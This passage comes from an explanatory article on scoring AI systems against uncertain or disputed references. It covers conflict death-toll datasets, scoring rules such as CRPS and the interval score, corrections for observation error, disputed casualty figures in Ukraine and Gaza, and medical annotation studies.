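| 1 | 2.2 | 1 to 5 | about 5 | 4 |
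| 100 | 131 | 100 to 215 | 2.2 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 8,300 to 13,600 | 1.6 | 5,300 |
| 100,000 | 93,000 | 74,000 to 110,000 | 1.5 | 37,000 |

The coders thus think that events with one recorded death had about two on average, which is under-reporting of roughly 100%. They put the under-reporting at about 30% for events with 100 recorded deaths, and they think recorded figures above about 23,000 are slightly too high on average. But they see a real risk that 24 is too high when it stands for "dozens", because journalists may write "dozens" when fewer people have died.

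These distributions describe the beliefs of 13 coders who train together and discuss difficult cases every week, so they could share the same mistakes. The study did not check their beliefs against a near-complete count like the Kosovo Memory Book. The coders also differ from one another. When the researchers left out one coder and predicted that coder's answers from the others', the predictions typically had nearly a third of the probability in the wrong intervals.

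The survey asked about well-covered and poorly covered conflicts separately, but the final formula leaves out media coverage so that anyone can apply it to any event. An event with 100 recorded deaths therefore gets the same distribution in a country full of reporters as in one with hardly any. An evaluator studying the effect of media coverage can't use the formula to correct for that effect. The formula also doesn't account for attacks that are missing from the record.

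Vesco and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2026, with a dataset and a software package that also work with future UCDP releases. The figures above come from the 2024 preprint, so an evaluator should take the distributions from the 2026 release.

### Are the gravest events the least certain?

In the survey, whether references are least reliable where errors matter most depends on how uncertainty is measured. In relative terms, small events are the least certain. The true toll of an event with one recorded death could easily be five times as high, while the range for 100,000 recorded deaths runs from about a quarter below that number to a tenth above it. In absolute terms, large events are less certain, because that range is 37,000 deaths wide. Vesco and colleagues use both measures. Their graph, on a logarithmic scale, shows uncertainty falling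 as the recorded toll rises, but their conclusion calls events with up to 100,000 deaths "considerably more uncertain" than events with 20 to 50.

Their simulations for Syria and Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022 show the difference. UCDP's record for Syria consists mostly of small events, and the estimated toll was almost 60% higher than the recorded one. In Ethiopia, a single entry accounts for 75,340 deaths. The estimated toll there was close to the recorded one, but there was about a 10% chance that the record was too low by at least 10,000 deaths and about the same chance that it was too high by at least that many.

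The choice of error measure therefore determines which references affect the score most. For estimating the total toll of a war, the error in the number of deaths matters, and a few huge events will dominate the score. Ratios are more useful for telling whether small attacks are becoming deadlier, and most of the uncertainty then comes from the small events.

For each country, the researchers drew a plausible toll for every event separately, added up the tolls, and repeated this 1,000 times. Errors in different events then largely cancel out in the total. But if reporters undercount a whole region because they can't get there, those errors won't cancel out, and the total is less certain than the simulation suggests.

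### Three ways to score a single answer

Suppose an evaluator's reference distribution for a massacre has a median of 1,000 deaths. The logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a 90% range of 439 to 2,276. The evaluator could check whether an answer is inside that range, measure its distance to the nearest bound, or calculate its expected error, which is its average distance from all the values the truth might have:

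$$\text{expected error} = E\,|\ln(\text{answer}) - \ln(\text{truth})|$$

In practice, the evaluator can draw a few thousand values from the distribution, measure the distance from the answer to each and take the average. The three rules give these results, with distances in natural logarithms:

| Answer | Inside the range? | Distance to the nearest bound | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
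| 2,000 | Yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | No | 0.79 | 1.61 |

An expected error of 0.40 means the answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The factor is about 2 for an expected error of 0.73 and 5 for 1.61.

Checking whether an answer is inside the range is easy to explain and needs only two numbers. But an answer of 2,280 fails even though 2,270 passes, and it gets the same mark as 50,000. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of range. An 80% range would end at about 1,900, so an answer of 2,000 would fail.

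The distance rule removes the sudden drop in score at the edge of the range, but it treats every answer inside the range as equally good. It suits an evaluator who trusts the two bounds but doesn't know which values between them are more likely.

Only the expected error scores 1,000 and 2,000 differently, and the difference depends on the shape of the distribution. If the evaluator had only the two bounds and assumed that every number between them was equally likely, the best answer would be about 1,360 instead of 1,000. The best answer also depends on how the evaluator measures error. With the original distribution but squared errors in numbers of deaths, it would be about 1,130. Evaluators should therefore tell a system how they will measure its errors before it answers.

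### Wide ranges make weak systems look good

Suppose a system's answers are always three times the median of the reference distribution. The references for routine events are precise, while those for high-stakes events are very uncertain. For an event with a median of 1,000 deaths, the scores would be:

| | Routine event | High-stakes event |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 850 to 1,180 | 190 to 5,200 |
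| Is an answer of 3,000 inside it? | No | Yes |
| Expected error of the answer | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Lowest expected error any answer could get | 0.08 | 0.80 |

If the evaluator only checks whether answers are inside the range, the system fails every routine event and passes every high-stakes one. In a test of 950 routine and 50 high-stakes events, it would score 5%. Giving each high-stakes event a weight of 20 would raise the score to 51%. The weights are supposed to make serious mistakes count for more, but here they add credit for passes that almost any answer would have earned.

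Scoring against UCDP's own ranges can also be too strict. When coders had a single figure, an answer must match it exactly, whereas a much wider set of answers passes when sources disagreed. The rule can therefore be strictest for events with one source, even though their true toll may be no better known than that of events with several.

Evaluators should report three more figures for each stratum alongside the score. The first is the typical width of the ranges, which shows how much the test could detect. The second is the best attainable score, which readers need to interpret an expected error, because an error of 1.24 is much worse when the best attainable is 0.08 than when it is 0.80. The third is the score of a naive baseline, such as always giving the median toll of past events. If the baseline's answers fall inside 90% of the high-stakes ranges, a system's score of 95% is very little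 evidence of skill.

### Correcting scores for errors in the reference

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because their instruments are imperfect. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that ordinary scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Scores also change with the quality of the observations, which can hide a real change in the forecasts. Ferro proposed corrected scores that, for any given truth, are right on average:

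$$E[\text{corrected score} \mid \text{truth}] = \text{score against the truth}$$

If the reference errors follow a bell curve with variance $\omega^2$ and a system gives a single number, the correction for squared error is simple:

$$\text{corrected squared error} = (\text{answer} - \text{reference})^2 - \omega^2$$

The reference errors add $\omega^2$ to the squared error on average, so the evaluator subtracts $\omega^2$. For death tolls, the answer and the reference would be logarithms of the tolls.

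Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, started from the reference instead. They took the score that a forecast would get against each possible truth and averaged it, given what the instrument recorded:

$$\text{new score} = E[\text{score against the truth} \mid \text{reference}]$$

This is the general form of the expected error in the massacre example. Bessac and Naveau tried it on a month of hourly wind speeds from a weather station in Wisconsin. The forecast's average log score, where lower is better, was 1.97 against the raw readings and 1.81 with the new method. The ideal score, which they calculated from a statistical model of the true wind, was 1.76. In simulations, a test based on the ordinary score rejected perfect forecasts too often, and did so more often as the readings became noisier.

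Ferro's method requires the evaluator to know how the record varies for a given truth, such as how often reporters miss an attack that happened. Bessac and Naveau's method requires knowing how likely each truth is for a given record, which also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose reporters miss 60% of attacks and never invent one. If half of all districts were attacked, a recorded "no" is wrong 37.5% of the time. If only 2% were attacked, it is wrong about 1.2% of the time. An evaluator could therefore reuse the 60% in another region with similar reporting, but not the 37.5%. The distributions from the UCDP coders give the probable truth for each recorded number, so they suit Bessac and Naveau's method.

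The two methods can disagree completely. In the worked example, System A's errors were independent of the reference's, and System B always repeated the reference. Suppose the evaluator knows only that each high-stakes reference has a 30% chance of being wrong, whatever the truth. Ferro's condition then gives an answer 1.75 marks for matching the reference and −0.75 for not matching. Bessac and Naveau's method gives 0.7 for a match and 0.3 otherwise:

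| High-stakes cases | True score | Ordinary score | Ferro | Bessac and Naveau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 66% | 90% | 56% |
| System B | 70% | 100% | 175% | 70% |

Ferro's correction gives the right result for A but an absurd one for B, because it assumes that the system's answers are unrelated to the reference's errors. That is false for a system that copies the reference. Similarly, a system that repeats every reference death toll has a squared error of 0, which the correction makes negative. Impossible values like these are a useful sign of shared errors, but a system that shares only some of the errors may get a believable score that is still too favorable.

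Bessac and Naveau's method is right for B and badly wrong for A. Because each reference has a 70% chance of being right, no answer can earn more than 0.7 marks. When A contradicts the reference, the method treats A as probably wrong, even if A has better information. A system that knew every true answer would match 70% of the references and score only 58%, well below B. If the reference median for a death toll is 1,000 but 2,000 people died, the correct answer gets an expected error of 0.73, while an answer of 1,000 gets 0.40.

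Bessac and Naveau prove that their score has the right average for a fixed forecast. A system's answers vary from case to case, so the result applies to them only if they contain no information about the truth beyond what is in the reference. This condition may hold for a model trained on the news reports behind a war's record, but it fails for one trained on hospital files. If evaluators don't know which kind of system they are testing, as is often the case, neither correction narrows the earlier range of 36% to 96% for A's true score.

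### Systems that answer with a range or a distribution

A system's output can also include its own uncertainty. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

If the system answers with an interval, the evaluator can use the interval score. For a 90% interval from $L$ to $U$, it is:

$$(U - L) + 20 \times \text{distance from the reference to the interval}$$

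The distance is zero if the reference is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. An interval of 439 to 2,276 scores 1,837, its width, if the reference is 1,000, but 16,317 if the reference is 3,000. The score therefore penalizes very wide intervals even when they contain the reference, unlike a test where the evaluator supplies the range.

If the system answers with a full distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

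$$\text{CRPS} = E|Z - r| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|Z - Z'|$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are two independent draws from the system's distribution and $r$ is the reference. The first term measures how far the draws are from the reference. The second adjusts for the spread of the distribution, so that a system scores best on average by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns. If the system gives a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

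Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, give an example with two forecasts of monthly deaths:

| Forecast | CRPS if nobody dies | CRPS if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of 0, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

If each outcome happens once, the more cautious second forecast averages 30, which is better than the first forecast's 41.41. But if people die in only one month out of ten, the first forecast averages about 9 and scores much better than the second.

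The challenge run by VIEWS, an early-warning project for armed conflict, tested 24 sets of such forecasts from 13 teams. The teams predicted monthly deaths in conflicts involving a government, either for whole countries or for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. The organisers tested the models on 2018 to 2023, and then on the real future from July 2024 to June 2025. They ranked the models by CRPS and also used the interval score and a log score that groups death tolls into bands such as 11 to 25.

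The organisers published the scores of some very simple baselines for 2018 to 2023:

| Baseline | Average CRPS, countries | Average CRPS, squares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 56.8 | 0.45 |
| The last known month will continue | 158.2 | 2.15 |
| Any of the past 12 months could recur | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| The same, including neighbouring squares | – | 0.45 |
| Random months from the past 20 years, anywhere | 56.2 | 0.45 |

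For the small squares, a forecast of zero deaths is very hard to beat because about 99% of the recorded values are zero. For countries, a few enormous death tolls dominate the average score. Nine of the zero-death baseline's ten worst scores came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and in these cases the reference could also be wrong by thousands of deaths. With about 190 countries and 72 months, a recording error of 10,000 deaths in one country and month could shift a baseline's average score by about 0.7, which is as large as the gap between predicting no deaths and drawing random months from around the world.

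The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that a simple baseline still led the rankings of real forecasts in February 2025, for both countries and squares. The baseline, "Conflictology", reuses the past 12 months. The runners-up for squares came from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's models in more detail. The team first predicted whether anyone would die in a square and then how many, partly because UCDP may record events and death tolls with different biases. On the test years, the models beat the baselines on all three scores with very few exceptions, but only by tiny margins. To find out whether these margins mattered, the team simulated forecasts of varying accuracy and found that a small gap in the score can reflect a sizeable difference in quality when almost every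 value is zero. The models clearly outperformed the baselines when the team ranked the results only for countries and years with recorded violence.

Evaluators should report such results separately, since these are the cases users care about, but they should also report results that include peaceful places. A test that leaves those places out favors a system that predicts violence everywhere. It also relies on UCDP's record to identify peaceful places, so it would exclude a country whose killings nobody reported.

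The challenge scored every forecast against one exact number, UCDP's best estimate. This was fair, because the organisers had asked for the number UCDP would record. But a model that correctly added the missing deaths would score worse than one that predicted the undercount. An evaluator who cares about the true toll could draw many values from a reference distribution, calculate the CRPS against each and take the average. In the massacre example, on the log scale, a system that gave exactly the reference distribution would score 0.28, better than the 0.40 for the best single number. But this is also an expected score, so a system that predicted the true toll exactly would again get no credit for it.

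### Diagnoses and other categories

A reference distribution can also cover categories. Suppose dermatologists judge that a rash has a 60% chance of being eczema, 30% of being psoriasis and 10% of being ringworm. If the evaluator keeps only the top diagnosis, a system that answers "eczema" gets 1 mark and one that answers "psoriasis" gets 0. Scoring against the full distribution gives them their expected marks, 0.6 and 0.3. A system that always picked the top diagnosis in cases like this would score 100% by the first method, although it would be wrong four times out of ten.

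*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using images of skin conditions. Several dermatologists each listed the possible diagnoses for a case. Standard evaluations merge such lists into one label, but the team used them to estimate the probability of each condition. Because a few doctors' lists can't determine those probabilities precisely, the team drew many plausible sets of them, scored the AI system against each set and averaged the results. They found that much of the dataset was seriously uncertain and that the standard method had greatly overstated the system's performance.

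The number of doctors matters as well as how they vote. If three out of five prefer eczema to psoriasis as the diagnosis, an evaluator with no prior view should put the chance that most dermatologists would prefer psoriasis at about one in three. If 300 out of 500 prefer eczema, that chance is close to zero. A reference distribution that recorded only "60% eczema" would be the same for both panels, even though the larger panel is much stronger evidence.

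A reference distribution can favour a different answer from the recorded one. In the convoy example, the news had missed deaths in 13 of the 50 high-stakes cases. If 25 of the 50 references are "no", a recorded "no" has a 52% chance of being wrong, so "yes" becomes the better answer in all 25 cases. The evaluator still can't tell which 13 are wrong, because the distribution gives all 25 the same 52%.

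## Scoring when sources dispute the answer

A reference distribution works well when judges are unsure of the answer, but in a dispute each side may give a precise answer and stand by it. In September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. In the same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) cites both figures to show how far such claims can differ.

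The average of the two figures, about 30,700, would be a poor reference answer because neither side holds that number. The midpoint also depends on the scale, and on a logarithmic scale it would be about 18,200. Either side could also move the average by changing its own claim. If Ukraine had claimed 100,000 deaths, the average would have risen to about 53,000 without any new evidence.

A better procedure has four steps:

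1. Decide whether the dispute is about facts, definitions or values.
2. Choose the references before seeing any system's results.
3. Score the systems against each reference separately.
4. Report which conclusions hold under every reference and which depend on the choice.

### What the two sides disagree about

If a complete recording of the event would settle the dispute, the two sides disagree about facts, such as whether a shell hit a clinic. They might instead disagree about definitions, such as whether people who starved count as war deaths, as in the estimates for Sudan. The evaluator can avoid that dispute by stating in the question which deaths count.

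If the two sides would still disagree about whether the fighters who took the town were terrorists or liberators, the dispute is at least partly about values, and no reference answer can settle it. The evaluator can instead ask what each side calls the fighters, because that question has a correct answer.

### Comparing systems under rival references

Suppose the army and a human rights group disagree about 10 of the 50 high-stakes cases in the convoy example. The army says that nobody died in any of the 10, and the rights group says that someone died in all of them. Three new systems take the test:

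| System | Right on the 40 undisputed cases | Same answer as the army on the other 10 | Score by the army's account | Score by the rights group's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 36 | 3 | 78% | 86% |
| D | 30 | 8 | 76% | 64% |
| E | 34 | 9 | 86% | 70% |

C scores higher than D using either source's answers, but whether C is better than E depends on which source one believes. Averaging the two scores would put C ahead of E by 82% to 78% and hide that dependence.

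The army may also be right about some of the 10 cases and the rights group about others. C is six cases ahead of D on the undisputed cases. If C and D give different answers to only five of the disputed cases, D can't catch up, whoever is right about each. If they differ on nine, D could be better. A lead is safe only if it is larger than the number of disputed cases on which the two systems differ.

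The evaluator has to choose the references before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can pick the account that favours a preferred system. If every claim were admitted as a reference, any party could block a conclusion by lying. One reasonable condition is that a source must explain how it reached its figure and let others check at least part of the evidence. The type of source is a poor guide to accuracy. Gibilisco and Steinberg point out in *Strategic Reporting* that it is not clear in advance whether a government's data or a non-governmental organisation's will be more accurate.

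### Soldiers' deaths in Ukraine

When the dispute is about facts, a statistical model can sometimes estimate the truth and each side's bias together. Radford and colleagues collected 4,609 claims about losses of people and equipment in the first year of the full-scale war. Of these, 3,858 came from Ukrainian sources and 247 from Russian ones. The rest came from the United Nations, the United States, Britain, open-source investigators and others. Nearly all were running totals, which the model treats like this:

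$$\ln(\text{expected report}) = \ln(\text{true losses so far}) + \text{bias of the source}$$

Each group of sources has its own bias for each side's losses and each type of loss. Further terms allow for claims such as "at least 50". The model gave these estimates for 23 February 2023:

| | Russian soldiers killed | Ukrainian soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the data | 523 | 67 |
| Estimated deaths | 76,687 | 17,223 |
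| 95% interval | 38,670 to 139,772 | 6,219 to 39,105 |
| Russian sources report, per death | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Ukrainian sources report, per death | Nearly 2 | About 1 |

The evidence that Ukrainian sources exaggerated Russian deaths is weak, because the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.4 reported deaths for each real one.

The claims alone can't produce these estimates, because the expected reports would be the same if the true losses were half as large and every source exaggerated twice as much. To choose between such possibilities, Radford and colleagues assume that biases centre on zero, so a source counts as unbiased unless there is evidence otherwise. Their "bias" is therefore the gap between a source's reports and the model's estimate. If every source missed the same deaths, the estimate would be too low and none would appear biased.

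An evaluator could use the estimates as a reference distribution, but a wide one, since the top of the range for Russian deaths is 3.6 times the bottom. Which side lost more soldiers is easier to score, because the model estimates Russian deaths at 1.6 to 14.5 times Ukrainian deaths. Russian sources would give the opposite answer, since the estimated biases imply that they put Russia's losses at about 23,000 and Ukraine's at about 74,000. An evaluator who accepted Russian official claims as a reference would have to report that the answer depends on the source.

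### Inferring the truth from how sources disagree

The Ukraine model is one of a family that statisticians call latent-truth or latent-class models. A well-known early version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates without any known true answers. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer in each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate how often each source would be wrong if the guesses were right.
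3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to sources with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

It may seem surprising that this can work at all. Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions, "yes" and "no" are equally often true, and each source is right with the same probability $a$ whichever is true. Let $b = 2a - 1$, and let $c_{12}$ be the share of cases on which sources 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $c_{12} = b_1 b_2$, and the same holds for the other pairs. So the agreement rates reveal how accurate each source is:

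$$b_1^2 = \frac{c_{12} \times c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. Then $b_1$ is 0.8, and source 1 must be right 90% of the time. (It could also be right 10% of the time, so the method has to assume that the sources are better than chance.)

The calculation fails when sources share errors. Suppose a hospital register is right 90% of the time, and two newspapers that print the same agency reports are right 70% of the time. The newspapers always agree with each other, and the register agrees with them on 66% of cases:

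| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital register | 90% | 66% |
| Newspaper 1 | 70% | 100% |
| Newspaper 2 | 70% | 100% |

Because the two newspapers agree, the model treats their answers as correct and counts every disagreement as an error in the register. Adding more cases wouldn't fix this, and a panel of language models with similar training could produce the same result.

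If the evaluator knows that two sources copy from each other, it is best to treat them as one. When nobody knows how much error the sources share, the evaluator can try several assumptions and see how the results change. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, did this with an AI system that gave yes-or-no answers about 1,144 spots on breast-cancer slides. Five readers had examined the spots both with and without another algorithm's suggestions on screen. Olayinka estimated how often the AI system would agree with a new reader like those five, rather than inferring the truth.

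The estimated agreement ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on the assumptions, but the difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero in most analyses. In the raw data, agreement was 54.7% in both conditions, although about a fifth of the individual comparisons switched between agreement and disagreement. The slides came from only five patients. In simulations, the comparison between conditions became unreliable when the link between the AI system's answers and the readers' answers differed between them. Comparisons can therefore be more robust than absolute scores, but only if the errors are related in the same way in both conditions.

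### Civilians killed by bombardment

Some disputes that look factual partly depend on definitions. UCDP puts each violent event into one of three categories: conflicts that involve a state, conflicts between other armed groups, and one-sided violence against civilians. Suppose shelling kills 40 civilians in a rebel-held town. If coders treat the shelling as part of the war between the army and the rebels, the deaths count towards that war's toll but not towards the army's total for one-sided violence.

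*The uncounted dead* argues that UCDP consistently makes this choice when governments kill civilians, citing evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. States have most of the means to bombard from a distance, and they control information and access to the places they hit. The article argues that, under cautious coding rules, the deaths then appear as by-products of battle instead of deliberate attacks. If so, the error in the reference data depends on the perpetrator. Rebels who shoot villagers at close range are more likely to appear in the one-sided data than an air force that bombs them.

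UCDP's coders try to trace each report to its original source because warring parties may misrepresent events. UCDP warns that some well-known death tolls become accepted through repetition, although they came from a warring party or an unknown source. Coders may therefore leave out an event if its details are too unclear. UCDP regards its best estimates as a baseline and thinks it very unlikely that fewer people died.

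UCDP's director defends the separate categories in *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg, 2025), a reply to a critique by ACLED's researchers. Öberg says that the one-sided category is meant to capture intentional attacks on unarmed civilians, such as massacres and genocides, and that adding other violence would make it less useful for studying them. All three categories include civilian deaths, so the victims of a bombardment can still appear in UCDP's figures for a war. Öberg also objects that the critics judged other datasets against ACLED's own data, which can show how datasets differ but not which is more accurate.

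The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines one-sided violence as armed force "against civilians" but gives no test of intent and no rule for bombardment. The definition leaves open whether "against" requires intent. If it does, classifying an attack depends on the factual question of whether the army aimed at the civilians, and the army often holds the evidence.

An evaluator can ask separately how many civilians were killed and how many were killed deliberately. Suppose an army killed 100 civilians in massacres and 400 in bombardments whose purpose is unclear. The answer to the first question is 500. For the second, the evaluator should score the system against both 100 and 500. An answer of 450 would be 10% too low if the bombardments were deliberate attacks on civilians, and four and a half times the correct figure if they were not.

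Two further rules could mislead an evaluator. The one-sided violence dataset includes an actor only in years when the best estimate is at least 25 civilian deaths. In other years it records no one-sided violence by that actor, even if the best estimate is 24 deaths. UCDP also doesn't count members of parliament or local councillors as civilians, and Pettersson notes that its definition of a civilian does not refer to the one in international law.

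Evaluators can also record the dispute itself. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, grades an incident as "confirmed" if a warring party has accepted responsibility, "fair" if at least two sources give reasonable evidence and name the attacker, and "contested" if no source says who was responsible. An evaluator can then report scores for each grade. But an air force that never admits killing civilians will have no confirmed incidents, so a test limited to that grade would mostly cover attacks by air forces that are more open about the harm they cause.

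### The death toll in Gaza

Gaza's death toll is a current example of a dispute about both facts and definitions. The count comes from the territory's Ministry of Health. If the ministry's figures are complete, 236,505 people had been killed or injured by October 2025, more than a tenth of the pre-war population (Crawford, 2025, *Human Toll in Gaza*). Crawford adds that the ministry faces many obstacles and that public health experts say it may have missed a significant number of violent deaths.

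A household survey can find deaths missing from official lists. Interviewers ask a sample of households who has died, and researchers scale up the answers to the whole population. In February 2026, a survey-based study estimated about 75,200 violent deaths in the first 16 months of the war, far more than the official count. According to Common Dreams' *Lancet Study Shows 75,000+ 'Killed Violently' in First 16 Months* (2026), the study's researchers said their results "contradict claims" that Gaza's health officials had inflated the toll.

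In June 2026, Sergio DellaPergola, an emeritus professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, challenged the estimate in a letter to *The Lancet Global Health*. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) describes their main concerns, and Eyal's Hebrew version of the article mentions GPS data as evidence that interviewers had covered some areas twice. In an opinion article, *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll*, Zlochin (2026) also objects that people have extended the estimate to deaths that the study never measured.

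Surveying an area twice makes the estimate too high only if that area had a higher death rate than the rest. Suppose 3% of residents died in nine areas and 10% in a tenth, an average of 3.7%. If interviewers visit the tenth area twice and nobody corrects for it, the estimate rises to 4.3%. If they visit one of the other nine twice, it falls slightly, to 3.6%. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims* reports that the critics worked from the survey's public data, so other researchers can remove the repeat interviews and see how far the estimate moves. Two related households could also report the same death, which would raise the estimate in any area.

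Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Gaza* describes another method, a statistical model that accounts for uncertainty in the data. Such a model can use incomplete records without treating them as exact, but its result depends on the assumptions made about unrecorded deaths. An estimate from overlapping lists, like the one for Kosovo, could miss whole families still under the rubble.

Sources also dispute how many of the dead were combatants. Israeli officials said that the army had killed 17,000 to 18,000 combatants and implied that these made up half of all deaths. Crawford (2025) argues that Israel's own military data show both claims are exaggerated. The answer here also depends partly on whether the evaluator counts, say, an unarmed Hamas official as a combatant.

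A question for an AI system should therefore specify an end date and whether to include deaths from hunger and disease. The evaluator can then score the answer against the ministry's count and the survey separately. An answer below the ministry's count for the same date is too low by both measures. If an answer falls between the two, the evaluator should report that it is too high by the ministry's count and too low by the survey. If anyone produces a survey estimate that corrects for the critics' objections, the evaluator should repeat the scoring with it.

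### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

Contested labels can also make a system look biased or neutral. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested six language models on 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The models read a description from ACLED's data and chose one of six event types, including "battle" and "violence against civilians". Four were general-purpose models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had been trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED. These were the errors between the two types in Cameroon:

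| Model | Battles labelled as violence against civilians (of 339) | Violence against civilians labelled as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 | 3 |

Muki and Owolabi treat ACLED's labels as a gold standard. They conclude that general-purpose models tend to label legitimate fighting as illegitimate, while the two specialised models are close to neutral. But suppose soldiers killed farmers and the only news report repeated the army's claim that they were rebels. ACLED might then record a battle. If Gemma correctly labelled the event an attack on civilians, the study would count this as an error, while a model that had learned to reproduce ACLED's labelling patterns would be marked correct.

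The specialised models' low error counts therefore show that they reproduce ACLED's decisions, which may not be neutral. Reproducing those decisions is also easier in this test because the descriptions come from the same ACLED records as the labels. If other coders classified the 62 disputed battles from the original reports, their labels would help show how many of Gemma's errors are real.

Calling battles legitimate, as the study does, is a value judgment. People can agree that a rebel attack on an army barracks fits ACLED's definition of a battle and still disagree about whether the attack was legitimate. An evaluator can score the label "battle" without taking a position on legitimacy.

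In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA was 31.7 percentage points less likely to choose "violence against civilians" for state actors than for other groups. Muki and Owolabi regard this as bias, but a model that copied ACLED's labels perfectly would show a similar gap if ACLED recorded fewer such attacks by the state. Among the events that ACLED labeled as violence against civilians, the model's detection rate was only 6.6 points lower for state actors. Even that smaller gap is reliable only if ACLED labels state and rebel violence equally well.

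One part of the study doesn't depend on ACLED's labels. The researchers added words to the descriptions and checked whether the models changed their answers. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of answers, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed 66.7%, but that figure comes from only six tests. A changed answer also isn't always a mistake, since an event that violates human rights may well be an attack on civilians.

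### When judges disagree about the question

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine language models from eight laboratories to rate 80 political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. The models rated each party from −10 to +10 on issues such as economic policy and the role of religion. Overall agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (interpreted like kappa), but Gara warns that the models may share a bias.

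The models disagreed most sharply about parties' attitudes to the state's basic political order, with ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. A party that overthrew one government and now defends another could count as an opponent of the old order or a supporter of the new one. The models agreed on the facts but differed on which order the question referred to. Gara had the widest disagreements coded three times, with the models' identities hidden from the coders, and traced about two thirds of the disagreement to interpretation.

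Suppose five models rate such a party at +8 and four at −8. The average is about +1, a rating that no model gave and that would mean the party has almost no view on the matter. Gara argues that a better definition can't remove the split, because choosing which order counts is a political judgement. An evaluator can still ask about each order separately and score both answers.

Other disagreements were easier to resolve. Many arose because some ratings reflected a party's promises and others its actions in office, so Gara now records the two separately. Gara also leaves a cell blank when a question doesn't apply to a party, because a zero would indicate a middle position the party doesn't hold. Written definitions of the scales reduced the average gap between two raters from 2.81 to 2.50 points. The method still needs checking against human experts. In an early trial, asking one model to base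 its ratings on cited documents changed them more than switching to another model did.

### X-rays that a panel could not decide

Indeterminate cases pose a different problem, because judges may agree that the evidence doesn't support a single answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the treatment of such cases can affect a result. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to each look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from an AI system and once without, 28 days apart. The system was deliberately unreliable and matched 70% of the labels in the public repository that the images came from.

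Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The study counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as arthritis. Grade 1 means doubtful, and the researchers had excluded images that the repository labeled grade 1. They asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images without seeing the repository's labels. After discussing their disagreements, the panel put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1.

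The researchers analysed these 23 images in three ways: leaving them out, counting them all as healthy and counting them all as arthritis. An odds ratio above 1 means that the students were more accurate with AI help:

| Reference | Images | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 | 0.178 |
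| Panel, grade 1 as healthy | 50 | – | – | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, grade 1 as arthritis | 50 | – | – | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The AI system seems to help when it is scored against the repository's labels, but the main analysis finds no significant benefit under any of the three treatments when the panel's grades are used instead.

Most of the difference comes from which images the researchers scored. Seeing the system's answer raised the students' agreement with the repository by 7.7 points on the 23 doubtful images but by 2.5 points on the other 27. On those 27, the main analysis found no significant benefit even when the students were scored against the repository's labels. The AI system had learned from labels in the same repository, so on the doubtful images its answers may have led the students to follow the repository's conventions instead of making them more accurate.

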